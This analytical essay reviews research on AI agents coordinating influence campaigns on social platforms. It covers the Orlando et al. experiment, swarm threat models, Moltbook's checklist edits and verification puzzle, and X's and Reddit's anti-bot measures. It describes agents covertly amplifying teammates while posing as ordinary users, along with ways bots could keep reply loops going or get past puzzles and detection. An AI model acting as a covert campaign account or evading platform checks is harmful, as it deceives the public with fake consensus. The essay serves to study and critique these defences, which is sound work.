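Even when the campaign agents didn't know who their teammates were, they picked a teammate for 83 per cent of their reshares, as the table shows. Random resharing would have produced about 18 per cent, because nine of the 49 other accounts were teammates. A post that praised the candidate and carried the hashtag was worth resharing whoever wrote it. The shared prompt therefore produced most of what an observer would have taken for teamwork.

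The reciprocity figures call for some caution because the published value of 0.70 seems too low for a density of 0.90. Ten agents have 90 possible links, counting each direction separately. At that density, 81 links exist and nine are missing. At most nine links can therefore lack a return link, so reciprocity should be at least 72/81, or 0.89. The researchers may have calculated density from pairs of agents, counting a pair as linked if either had responded to the other. The comparison between conditions would still be fair if they used the same method throughout.

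The first version of the paper, by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), reported three runs of each condition, and the final version reports ten. Most of the averages barely changed. The hashtag figures, including their standard deviations, are identical in both versions, so they probably still describe the original three runs.

### Knowing the team or having orders to help it

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on strategy, but the difference depends on the measure. Knowing teammates did slightly better than voting on density. It increased resharing overlap by 0.03, compared with 0.08 for voting, and produced about two fifths of voting's increase in hashtag use and a fifth of its increase in text similarity. Agents engaged with one another to a similar degree in both cases, but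 discussing and voting did more to make them say and share the same things.

Resharing overlap followed a similar pattern in a larger simulation with 100 campaign agents among 500. It was 0.28 with a common goal, 0.32 with known teammates and 0.40 with voting. Text similarity was slightly higher with known teammates than with voting. Reciprocity rose by about the same proportion as density, as it would if agents simply made more links, so the rise isn't separate evidence that they were repaying favours.

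The more serious problem is that the prompt naming the teammates, shown in the appendix, also told agents that they must actively coordinate with them and added, "Coordination is not optional". This contradicts the paper's main text, which states that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination and that the conditions differed only in the information they had. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of knowing one's teammates. Doing so would require two more conditions, one with the list of names but no order to cooperate, and one with the order but no names.

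After a single instruction at the start, agents supported one another for 50 steps without a meeting or a central plan. Feedback probably helped. One agent explained that it wanted to reshare a post because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". If other agents reasoned the same way, the team had a small ranking loop, in which each reshare gave the next member a reason to add another.

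The effect on ordinary agents was modest. They reshared the average campaign post 0.75 times when the campaign agents had only a common goal, 1.02 times when those agents knew their teammates and 1.19 times when those agents voted. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience became no more diverse. These results are weak evidence of how people would react, because the ordinary agents ran on the same model as the campaign agents, which made up a fifth of the population and faced no moderators. Smaller models often failed to produce suitable campaign posts.

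### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Collusion normally means a secret agreement to pursue a shared aim at someone else's expense. The agents with only a common goal don't fit this description, because they had no agreement and didn't know they had partners. Those that knew their teammates were closer to it, since they worked together while posing as ordinary users, but they were following an order. The voting agents fit best, because they met in private, settled on a plan and hid it from everyone else, but the researchers had chosen the aim, picked the team and set up the meetings.

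An article from the researchers' institute, Ballon's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), describes a hypothetical campaign of this kind running "without a single human being in the loop". It also describes a hostile government or other bad actor setting the goal and designating the team. Both descriptions can be accurate because human involvement ends before the first post. But if anyone colludes in such a campaign, it is the people who set it up and use the agents to carry it out.

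Agents would show collusion of their own if, despite having unrelated owners and no common goal, they started favouring particular accounts more than they would independently. The evidence would be stronger if they did so against their owners' wishes. The experiment wasn't designed to look for this. Whether agents collude on their own matters to anyone deciding whom to hold responsible or whether ordinary agents need monitoring for spontaneous collusion, though it hardly matters to readers misled by fake popular support.

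### Finding teams by what they reshare

Researchers often look for coordinated accounts by comparing what they reshare. Suppose one account has reshared posts A, B and C, and another has reshared B, C and D. Writing 1 for each post an account reshared and 0 for each it didn't, in the order A, B, C, D, gives the lists (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity of the two accounts is

posts in common ÷ √(posts reshared by the first × posts reshared by the second) = 2 / √(3 × 3) = 2/3

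It would be 1 if they had reshared exactly the same posts and 0 if they had none in common.

This simple version treats all posts equally, but two accounts that reshared the same obscure posts are more suspicious than two that reshared the day's biggest story. Orlando and colleagues therefore used a weighted version in which rarely reshared posts count for more. If B and C are popular and have a weight of 0.1 each, while A and D have a weight of 1, the similarity drops from 0.67 to 0.02. Swapping the weights, so that B and C are the rare posts, raises it to more than 0.99.

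A high similarity score still doesn't prove that anyone arranged the behavior. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that viral trends and memes also lead people to act in sync. In their data on the 2019 British election, accounts count as coordinated if they are linked by the top 1 per cent of similarity scores. This rule would always label some accounts as coordinated, even if every account acted independently. The researchers therefore call the accounts coordinated without claiming that they are fake.

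False alarms are more likely when agents run on the same model. If two agents see the same 25 posts and each reshares three at random, they will have 3 × 3 / 25 = 0.36 posts in common on average, for an unweighted similarity of 0.12. If both run on a model that leads them to pick their three at random from the same five posts, they will have 3 × 3 / 5 = 1.8 posts in common on average, for a similarity of 0.6. They would then look far more coordinated than the voting team in the experiment, even though neither agent has seen what the other did.

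The ordinary agents in the simulation had an overlap of only 0.11 although they all ran on Llama, so a shared model doesn't always lead to high overlap. But these agents had different profiles and opposing politics, and much of each feed was random. A hundred agents with the default personality file and the same list of new posts would probably overlap much more.

An independent baseline would show how much the suspicious accounts' reshares overlap when the agents can't respond to one another. An investigator could save the posts that the accounts saw, show them to fresh copies of the same agents with all signs of the others' activity removed, and record what each copy would reshare. If the copies overlap by 0.6, then an overlap of 0.62 among the real accounts needs little further explanation, while an overlap of 0.9 means that something besides the agents' independent responses to those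 posts contributed.

The ordinary agents are not a true baseline for the campaign agents, because they had different instructions. Overlap was 0.11 for the ordinary agents and 0.35 for the voting team, and two thirds of that gap was already there when the campaign agents had only a common goal. Fresh copies with the same campaign prompt might reproduce much of that earlier difference without any contact. On a real platform, investigators would have to use a substitute for these copies, such as unrelated accounts that saw similar posts. Posting times can provide a second clue, though they proved hard to interpret on Moltbook.

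### The case for concern, and a real campaign

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could make influence campaigns much more effective. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. The main danger it describes is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to agree, but agreement among a thousand accounts is no better evidence than one account's opinion if a single operator controls them all.

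Earlier campaigns often reached few people. In the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human operators, which agents would remove. They say the harms would depend heavily on how platforms rank posts and what they moderate. They also acknowledge that swarms would be hard to tell apart from real grassroots movements, which often come in sudden bursts too, and that people could discredit one another with false accusations of being a bot.

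Several of the same researchers helped build a simulator to study such campaigns. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, placed 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated civilians, with a hidden manager that read progress reports and sent the campaign agents guidance. They ran each simulation 13 times, and each time paired it with a run that had the same civilians but no campaign. The measure of success was

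lift = change in civilians' average attitude with the campaign − change without it

with the sign reversed when the campaign wanted to lower the attitude. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for reduced trust in public institutions.

The paired runs are a strength, but the simulator doesn't test whether a post persuades anyone. A language model rates how persuasive the post is and which side it supports, and a formula multiplies that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other weights to set how far the civilian's attitude shifts. The formula doesn't appear to allow a message to backfire, so a positive lift was close to certain once enough civilians saw the campaign's posts. The manager could also read the civilians' attitudes directly, which no real campaign can do. Olejnik and colleagues state that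 the results don't estimate persuasion in the real world.

By the end of the campaign against public institutions, 43 per cent of the civilians' measured posts were about that topic. This could be a runaway topic, but the researchers didn't measure its share in the runs without a campaign, and civilians may discuss public institutions a lot anyway.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed on how much coordinated accounts achieve. For the 2019 British election, Di Marco and colleagues compared how many outside accounts the coordinated accounts reached directly with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. The coordinated accounts had limited influence. In state-backed campaigns from other countries, some groups of accounts were placed well enough to spread a post at least as widely as the best-connected users could. This second result comes from simulations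 of how posts spread over real resharing networks, so it measures the accounts' potential reach, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported on two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew relatively few likes, views or replies. The operators did better with seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names, and one of these outlets had almost 2 million followers on Facebook.

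According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that, among the campaigns it examined, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Fluent comments are now easy to produce, but the Iranian operators still needed readers, and they used existing publications to reach them.

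This is evidence that AI-written comments don't spread easily by themselves, but it isn't a test of a swarm. People ran the campaign and used ChatGPT as a writing tool, and there is no sign that agents chose what to post or supported one another. OpenAI also could only report on campaigns that used its own models and that it caught, and these may not include the most successful ones.

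## What happened when Moltbook changed its agents' instructions

Moltbook can try to slow a feedback loop by editing its agents' checklist, without moderating any posts. Agents that follow the heartbeat routine fetch the checklist from Moltbook's server on each visit, so an edit reaches all of them within one timer interval.

To study the effects of such edits, Zerhoudi and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages. It held 41 copies of three Moltbook files dated between 30 January and 5 March: 27 of the skill file, 12 of the checklist and 2 of a file of rules. The researchers compared successive copies and found six changes. They then compared activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

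| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with comments fell from 90% to 32%; median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Posts and comments on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
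| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, the largest community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post becomes public; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just to fill a gap | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

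### Limits and advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that enforced limits take effect immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. In their main example, the skill file encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist had no step for it, and 97.3 per cent of comments never got an upvote. The new checklist told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

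The paper reports that comment upvoting then rose by a relative 10.7 per cent, with the share of comments that had an upvote going from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. The new checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Agents seem to have largely ignored these two steps as well, at least for the first four days.

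The evidence on limits is also mixed. The comment limit of 31 January had no visible effect, and some accounts clearly exceeded it. EnronEnjoyer, one of the four accounts behind the burst of 5 February, wrote about 46,000 comments, probably nearly all on that day. After 8 February, new agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, although the limit was three. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the largest fall in posting to a piece of advice, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while".

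The archived files record what Moltbook told agents, but they can't show which limits its server enforced or when it began enforcing them. Whether the server enforced a limit probably matters more than how the file worded it, because a server limit applies to every account. A model can ignore a limit that exists only in a file, and a script that never fetches the file won't be affected by it.

### What else was going on

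Between 4 and 6 February, Moltbook's agents wrote up to 2.2 million comments a day. On 11 and 12 February, posts reached 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. Daily posts then halved after Moltbook redesigned the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute all three shifts to the instruction changes, but they had no control group of agents that kept the old instructions, and much else changed at the same time.

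The surge in comments fits the new 30-minute timer, which let each agent visit up to 48 times a day instead of six. But scripts must have contributed too, because 2.2 million comments would have required 22,000 agents all writing up to the limit of 100 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the number of daily active agents in early February at over 15,000, and few of these can have reached the limit.

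No instruction change coincides with the second swing. The 8 February limits came three days earlier and should have reduced posting. The token-minting craze explains the surge in posts much better, and agents that joined to mint had little reason to comment.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that comments collapsed. The posts they could still find from 10 to 16 February averaged 1.7 comments each, or about 5,600 comments a day in total. But they found only 3,600 to 4,400 posts a day, a tiny fraction of the peak in the other dataset.

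Deletions could account for much of this gap. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and found that Moltbook had removed 57,093 of them in between, mostly token spam. Their count would miss any post that was both published and removed between those dates. Removing the spam didn't revive discussion. Comments per remaining post fell from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 8.3 during the spam crisis of 7 to 9 February, and to 1.7 afterwards.

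The comparison periods also overlap. The week after 31 January includes the new timer of 5 February and the shutdown, which *The Moltbook Illusion* dates to the same day as the first change. The week after the timer change includes the limits of 8 February and the start of the flood of minting posts. Those posts received hardly any comments, so they could have reduced the share of posts with comments regardless of the timer setting.

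The flood also makes the result for new agents harder to interpret. Their number rose from 24,478 in the week before 8 February to 68,629 in the week after. Their first-day comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, while their posts barely changed. A limit of 20 comments could produce such a fall only if fewer than 2 per cent of the earlier newcomers had written nearly all the comments, at roughly 1,500 each. A few scripts may have done that. But comments per agent would also have fallen this way without any limit if many newcomers had joined to mint tokens.

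For the cryptocurrency ban, other posts in the same community can serve as a rough control group. The researchers report that cryptocurrency's share of m/general fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, which makes it possible to work out the number of other posts:

before: 24,055 / 0.405 − 24,055 ≈ 35,300 a day

after: 4,167 / 0.357 − 4,167 ≈ 7,500 a day

Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent and other posts by 79 per cent. If both had fallen by 79 per cent, there would have been about 5,100 cryptocurrency posts a day. The actual figure was 18 per cent lower, a much smaller effect than the overall drop of 83 per cent. The ban may have had a delayed effect, since cryptocurrency's share of posts was down to 15.1 per cent in the week before 25 February, but it then rebounded to 53.1 per cent.

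Posts halved in March, but they had more than doubled after 25 February, so even after the fall they were 45 per cent above their level before the rise. The researchers split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new checklist, although they think it went live around 1 March. If so, the new instructions were already live for the last few days of the "before" period.

De Marzo and colleagues found that activity declined slowly after the launch. That decline would reduce posts even without a change to the instructions, but not by half in a few days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* shows roughly flat activity after mid-February, so some of the late rise and fall may come from how the researchers collected posts.

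Moltbook could easily have run a controlled test by sending the old checklist to a random half of its agents and the new one to the rest. Wilson and colleagues made similar comparisons on a small scale, but they varied other files and gave all thirteen agents the same checklist.

### Do agents restrain one another?

Agents could also slow a loop themselves by downvoting posts or objecting to them, but they almost never downvoted. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments (0.016 per cent) got a downvote. Few comments got votes of any kind, so votes on posts are a better guide. Posts got 19,340 downvotes and 3.16 million upvotes, which means about 0.6 per cent of the votes were negative. The researchers cite 10 to 20 per cent for Reddit.

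Downvotes remained rare. De Marzo and colleagues found that they made up 0.31 per cent of all votes over eight months, and the share was, if anything, lower in large discussions than in small ones. Votes therefore did much to strengthen the feedback loop in the ranking and almost nothing to weaken it, so popular posts fell mainly because they aged.

Downvotes also did little to single out harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automated classifier to find the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious messages. These authors had 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 196 across the whole site. The classifier rated nearly all of one author's messages as harmful, and that author received 165 of the group's 218 downvotes, so agents did occasionally react to an extreme case.

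Written objections were more common. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as urging action if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "run", "must" and "how to". By this measure, 18.4 per cent of posts urged action. These posts drew a larger proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, and slightly fewer endorsements. Insults were rare in both groups.

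This may mean that agents police risky advice, but keywords are a crude way to detect it. "Do" is on the list, so a harmless question could count as urging action. A post warning agents not to run a dangerous program would count too, and a reply agreeing that the program was "unsafe" would count as a caution against the post. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but describe no statistical test. They also could not tell whether any agent carried out the instructions or changed its mind after a warning.

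*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that when another agent challenged a post on Moltbook, the author followed up 1.8 per cent of the time and almost never repaired the problem. In the first six months of comparable Reddit communities, authors followed up 38.8 per cent of the time but made repairs in only 2.9 per cent of cases. The Moltbook data cover three early weeks, when the agents' checklist had no step for reading replies, so many authors may never have seen the challenge.

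Criticism can also increase the activity being criticized. Chen and colleagues describe a popular post titled "Moltbook is Broken (And We're Pretending It's Not)", which collected 4,440 comments. Unlike a downvote, which only makes a post less visible, a critical comment gives agents something else to answer and may move the post up where comments affect ranking.

### A puzzle to keep people out

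When Moltbook opened, it couldn't tell an agent from a person with a script, according to a researcher at the security company Wiz quoted by Fortune (2026). It later added the garbled, lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle that agents must solve before a post becomes public. Wilson and colleagues report that ten failures lead to a suspension.

A language model can read the garbled text quickly, but a person would find it tedious and a simple script couldn't read it at all. The puzzle should deter people who type their posts by hand or submit them with a simple script, but it can't stop someone who writes a post and has a model solve the puzzle.

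*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes such tests as a way to obtain evidence that a language model took part in an interaction. That evidence doesn't show who chose the subject or wrote the text. The puzzle also doesn't stop owners from telling their agents what to post. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) reprints the view of Cobus Greyling, who works at the agent company Kore.ai, that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". This is an overstatement for agents that choose their own subjects on a timer, but even those agents have instructions from a person when they pass the puzzle.

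The puzzle can still make flooding the site more expensive. Xu and Li tested eight models on their own reading puzzles. The models got 96.5 per cent right and used 1,647 tokens per puzzle on average. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two apparent spam campaigns that published a total of 7,179 posts on 31 January, before Moltbook had a puzzle. At Xu and Li's average, solving a puzzle for each post would have taken about 12 million tokens. That would probably cost only a few dollars on a cheap model, but pasting text costs almost nothing. A spammer might avoid this expense by working out how Moltbook garbles its sums and writing a program to undo the garbling. Xu and Li recommend keeping the templates behind such puzzles secret and replacing them regularly.

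Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, when it appeared in the skill file, but *When Agents Talk* dates it to early February. The earlier date fits the data better, because in the week before 25 February, 60.3 per cent of posts were already marked "verified" and 10.9 per cent were marked "failed". So the table probably doesn't compare the site with and without a puzzle.

Because spam increased after 25 February, the researchers conclude that the puzzle failed. But the share of verified posts also fell, to 27.6 per cent, and most of the rest were still pending. The number of verified posts per day was

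before: 12,176 × 0.603 ≈ 7,340

after: 31,629 × 0.276 ≈ 8,730

If only verified posts were visible, the feed grew by 19 per cent while submissions grew by 160 per cent, so the puzzle would have held back most of the surge. The researchers don't report how much of the spam was verified, so it's unclear how much of it agents would have seen in the feed. The researchers collected the pending posts through Moltbook's public interface, so agents using that interface may have been able to read them too.

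### One file for every agent

A shared checklist can change the loop gain across a whole site. Suppose that the gain is 1.2 and that an edit halves how often agents reply. If a share w of the agents obey, and they were as active as the others, the new gain is

gain = 1.2 × (1 − w/2)

This is below one once more than a third of agents obey. The platform doesn't have to find runaway threads or persuade thousands of owners to change their settings. But the agents that obey may not be the ones causing the trouble. If scripts write most of the spam and never read the checklist, asking agents to post less would reduce other posts without reducing the spam.

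An edit can also push agents to behave alike. If Moltbook added a suggested subject to the checklist, thousands of agents could write about it within half an hour without reading one another's posts.

Even an example in a file may have this effect. Every sample post in all 41 archived copies was addressed to m/general, and that community received 63.4 per cent of all posts. Much of this was minting spam, but Chen and colleagues still found 66 per cent of posts there after filtering out spam in their own data. The example can't be the only cause, since m/general is also one of the communities that new agents join by default.

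A mistaken or malicious edit would spread as quickly as a helpful one, a danger Willison pointed out when the site opened. Moltbook could reduce this danger by sending each new version to a random tenth of its agents first. It could then see whether the edit worked by comparing them with the other nine tenths, a control group that the six changes lacked.

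## How X, Reddit and Digg responded to automated accounts

General platforms can remove accounts, limit what programs may do and change how they rank posts, but they can't edit agents' instructions as Moltbook can, because each agent's owner writes them. In 2026, X mostly limited what programs may do, while Reddit focused on identifying which accounts have a person behind them. Digg reopened to the public in January and closed in March, and its chief executive largely blamed bots for the closure.

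### X stops apps from paying for posts

X first acted against apps, mostly connected with cryptocurrencies, that rewarded people for promoting a project on X, a business known as "InfoFi" (information finance). According to The Block's *X users celebrate crackdown on 'plague' of AI-led reply spam*, X's new terms banned apps from giving out tokens, points or cash for engagement. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said in January that InfoFi had caused "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" and that X had cut off the apps' access, according to Social Media Today.

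The ban could weaken all of the feedback routes by giving owners less reason to run agents, but it doesn't block any of them. The effect would be indirect, because an agent on a timer keeps posting until its owner switches it off.

X also tried a ranking change that month. A rumour among cryptocurrency users held that replying to hundreds of posts a day would increase an account's reach, and short replies such as "GM" (good morning) flooded the site. Bier denied the rumour and had the algorithm penalize very short posts, but quickly reversed the change after the cryptocurrency users objected.

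### The reply rule

X restricted replies sent through its API, the interface that most permitted bots use to read and write posts without opening the website. Under a rule dated 23 February in X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, a program can reply only if the author of the original post has "summoned" its account by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts.

The rule, which Bier called a way to "close the front door", covers the self-serve tiers, where developers sign up online and pay by use or subscription. Large customers on Enterprise contracts are exempt. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X suggested the Enterprise tier to companies that need unprompted replies, for example in customer service. Cubbins, of the technology site PiunikaWeb, reports that X also exempted apps it classes as public utilities.

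Suppose that bot A posts about battery prices. Bot B searches X for "battery prices" and replies to every post it finds, and both bots answer every reply they get. Before 23 February, B would have replied to A's post, A would have answered, and B would have answered that. Each message would have drawn exactly one reply, so the gain would have been one and the loop could have continued indefinitely.

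X now refuses bot B's first reply to bot A, because A's post neither mentions nor quotes B. A can't easily invite B to reply, either. Ordinal, a tool for managing social media accounts, reproduces an error message in which X tells developers that their access package doesn't allow new posts with mentions. Since 20 April, self-serve apps also can't quote posts through the API. Two bots on these tiers therefore can't start a conversation by themselves.

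The bots may be able to continue an exchange that somebody else starts. Suppose a person writes a post that mentions both bots, and both reply. According to the same error message, a program replying in a conversation may mention accounts that are already taking part. Bot A can then summon bot B by mentioning it, and B can summon A the same way in its answer. If X counts the handle it attaches to every reply as a mention, the bots don't need to add one.

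X's *Developer Guidelines* also limit bots to one reply per interaction, which stops a bot from answering the same message more than once. But if every new reply counts as a new interaction, two bots can obey the limit and still reply to each other indefinitely, because the limit keeps the gain (the average number of replies each message draws) at one rather than below it. With three bots that all mention one another, each message could draw two replies. The tenth round would then contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 replies for each initial message.

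The cost would probably end such an exchange first. Each summoned reply costs $0.01. If the two bots replied every 4.55 seconds, the median on Moltbook, they would post about 19,000 replies a day, and their owners would together pay $190. X's guidelines also require a bot to have X's approval before it posts AI-generated replies, but the technical block checks only whether the bot was summoned.

### Routes that X left open

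The reply rule doesn't affect the imitation loop. Bot B can still read A's post and write its own about battery prices, because X's *Automation rules* allow automated original posts that comply with the other rules. OpenTweet, which sells a posting service, advises customers in its help page *Fix* (2026) to turn the replies they can no longer send into original posts. If many follow this advice, the rule will have moved part of the activity from replies to the imitation loop. X also forbids identical or similar posts across several accounts, and posts that use trending topics to gain visibility. But the ban on copies is hard to enforce because a model can easily reword a post.

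X has done more about the ranking loop. Under its guidelines, a user must initiate every like, and apps may not like posts automatically by keyword, account or schedule. In April, X removed the ability to like and follow through the API from its self-serve tiers. A bot may still repost from a chosen list of accounts for information or entertainment, but not in bulk. If bots include one another in these lists, they can still increase one another's visibility.

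Roboin (2026) describes an option introduced in March that lets an author accept replies only from followers of the accounts the author follows, which keeps most unknown bots out of a thread. In May, X capped unverified accounts at 50 posts and 200 replies a day, according to Hypebeast's *X Just Capped Free Accounts at 50 Daily Posts and 200 Replies*. The old limit was 2,400 posts. Anyone can avoid the new caps by paying $3 a month, and spammers can also spread their posts across more accounts.

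### Removals on X and the missing measurements

Automated replies continued after February. In late July, Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. At the cap of 200 replies each, those accounts could post 8.4 million replies a day. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects Bier's posts from the following day. Most of the accounts had been posting about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies. So the January ban had not removed the profit motive, since a sponsor can pay an account's owner directly without an app that uses the API.

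Spammers also kept finding new methods. Bier said that one spammer had changed tactics 40 times in six months, and that X had just blocked a method involving replies from Grok, its own chatbot. X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, compared with months under its previous management. Programs that operate the website through a browser, as a person would, don't need the API at all. X permanently suspends accounts that do this, but it has to detect them first, and on Moltbook irregular timing was not a reliable sign that a human controlled an account.

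In August, X said it had found a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts, as TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports. About 200 of them had posted content opposing AI data centres.

All these figures come from X, and none measures the effect of the reply rule. Measuring that effect would require knowing what share of replies were automated before and after 23 February, ideally with Enterprise accounts as a comparison group. Outsiders would have trouble collecting this data because X's developer terms forbid using the API to measure spam, with limited exceptions, and forbid publishing research on rule-breaking content without written permission. Researchers in the European Union can apply for access under a separate legal route.

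Data on wrongly flagged users is just as scarce. Search Engine Journal quotes one person who received a spam notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. One case is not enough to estimate the error rate. If X had been wrong about 1 per cent of the 42,000 accounts, it would have removed 420 legitimate users.

### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its main changes on 25 March under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". From 31 March, permitted automated accounts carry a label on their profiles. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, programs built on Reddit's developer platform are labelled "Developer Platform App", and other registered or identified automated accounts are labelled "App". Reddit offered some developers a bounty for registering and moving their apps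 to its platform.

Reddit may ask an unlabelled account to verify that a human runs it if the account behaves like a program. One signal is how fast it posts, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Reddit also planned to use reports from other users, including comments that accuse an account of being a bot. Reddit may restrict an account that fails the check. Huffman said that checks would be rare. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks relied at first on Face ID and passkeys, which let people confirm a login with their own device.

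A passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", in Reddit's words. An owner could unlock a phone for an agent and then let it post. The owner could also do this for many accounts, because a passkey doesn't prove that each account belongs to a different person. World ID, an eye-scanning service that Reddit was considering, is meant to prove this without revealing a name. It would make it harder for one owner to run a hundred accounts, but it still wouldn't show who writes the posts on a verified account. Moltbook's arithmetic puzzle, which tests for a model instead of a person, doesn't show this either.

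Reddit deliberately leaves part of this gap open. Huffman wants a live human behind each account but has no plans for a sitewide ban on people using AI to write, though individual communities can set stricter rules. An owner who pastes in a model's replies by hand can therefore keep a loop going without breaking any sitewide rule, but much more slowly than an agent could.

The checks could also affect the wrong people. PPC Land (2026) describes users' fears that Reddit would demand biometric data from people it had mistaken for bots, or that opponents would report someone as a bot to silence an unpopular view. A volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine work might get the label even if they write every comment themselves. These worries were about the announcement and don't show how often such errors occurred.

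### Reddit's numbers

Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. PPC Land first presented this as part of a crackdown, then corrected its article because the figure describes a long-standing operation, so the removals aren't an effect of the March changes. The figure is also of little use for estimating loop gain, which depends on accounts that read and respond, because many of the removed accounts may never have posted.

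In July, Reddit reported more direct figures, which Hutchinson (2026) summarizes in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*. Its newer detection systems stopped about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam had fallen 20 per cent in a year. Twenty-three million views a day would be roughly one for every five of the 121.4 million daily users Reddit had at the end of 2025. The labels and checks can't have caused all of the drop, because they had existed for only about three months of that year. Reddit had also started using language models to find coordinated posts, and it didn't publish separate figures for the effect of each measure.

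Spammers have a growing incentive to target Reddit because chatbots often cite it. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant disguised advertising there so that ChatGPT or Gemini will repeat it. This is another way one program's output can become another's input, and it becomes a loop if people or agents post the chatbot's recommendation back on Reddit.

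Votes are a cheap way into that loop. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each in November, and estimated that 40 cents would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The price comes from a seller's website, so it doesn't show how many of the votes would survive Reddit's filters. If they all did, the effect could be large. Under the Reddit ranking formula used in the OASIS simulator, going from 1 net upvote to 21 is worth

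log₁₀(21) × 12.5 hours ≈ 16.5 hours

of freshness. The planted post would rank level with a post that had one upvote and was 16.5 hours newer. Labels on registered apps don't prevent this, because accounts that sell votes have no reason to register.

### Digg: when votes stop meaning anything

Digg was a popular site for sharing links in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025. They expected AI to help with moderation, and the Columbia Journalism Review quotes Ohanian as saying that "AI should handle the grunt work in the background", including hunting down spam. The new site opened to the public in January 2026 and closed on 13 March.

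Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, described an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined voting and engagement. Spammers arrived within hours of the launch. In a passage that sdinfoserv quotes in *Digg Relaunch Fails*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, Mezzell said the spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. They wanted to push other websites up Google's results, so at least some of this activity had a commercial motive and didn't begin with agents reacting to one another.

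A new site that ranks posts by votes is easy for bots to manipulate because few people vote on it. If a typical post gets 20 votes from people, 30 bots can decide what reaches the front page, but they would hardly matter on a site where popular posts get 2,000. Once the bots' choices are at the top, people see them and add genuine votes. If spam drives people away, fewer genuine votes remain, and it takes even fewer bots to control the front page.

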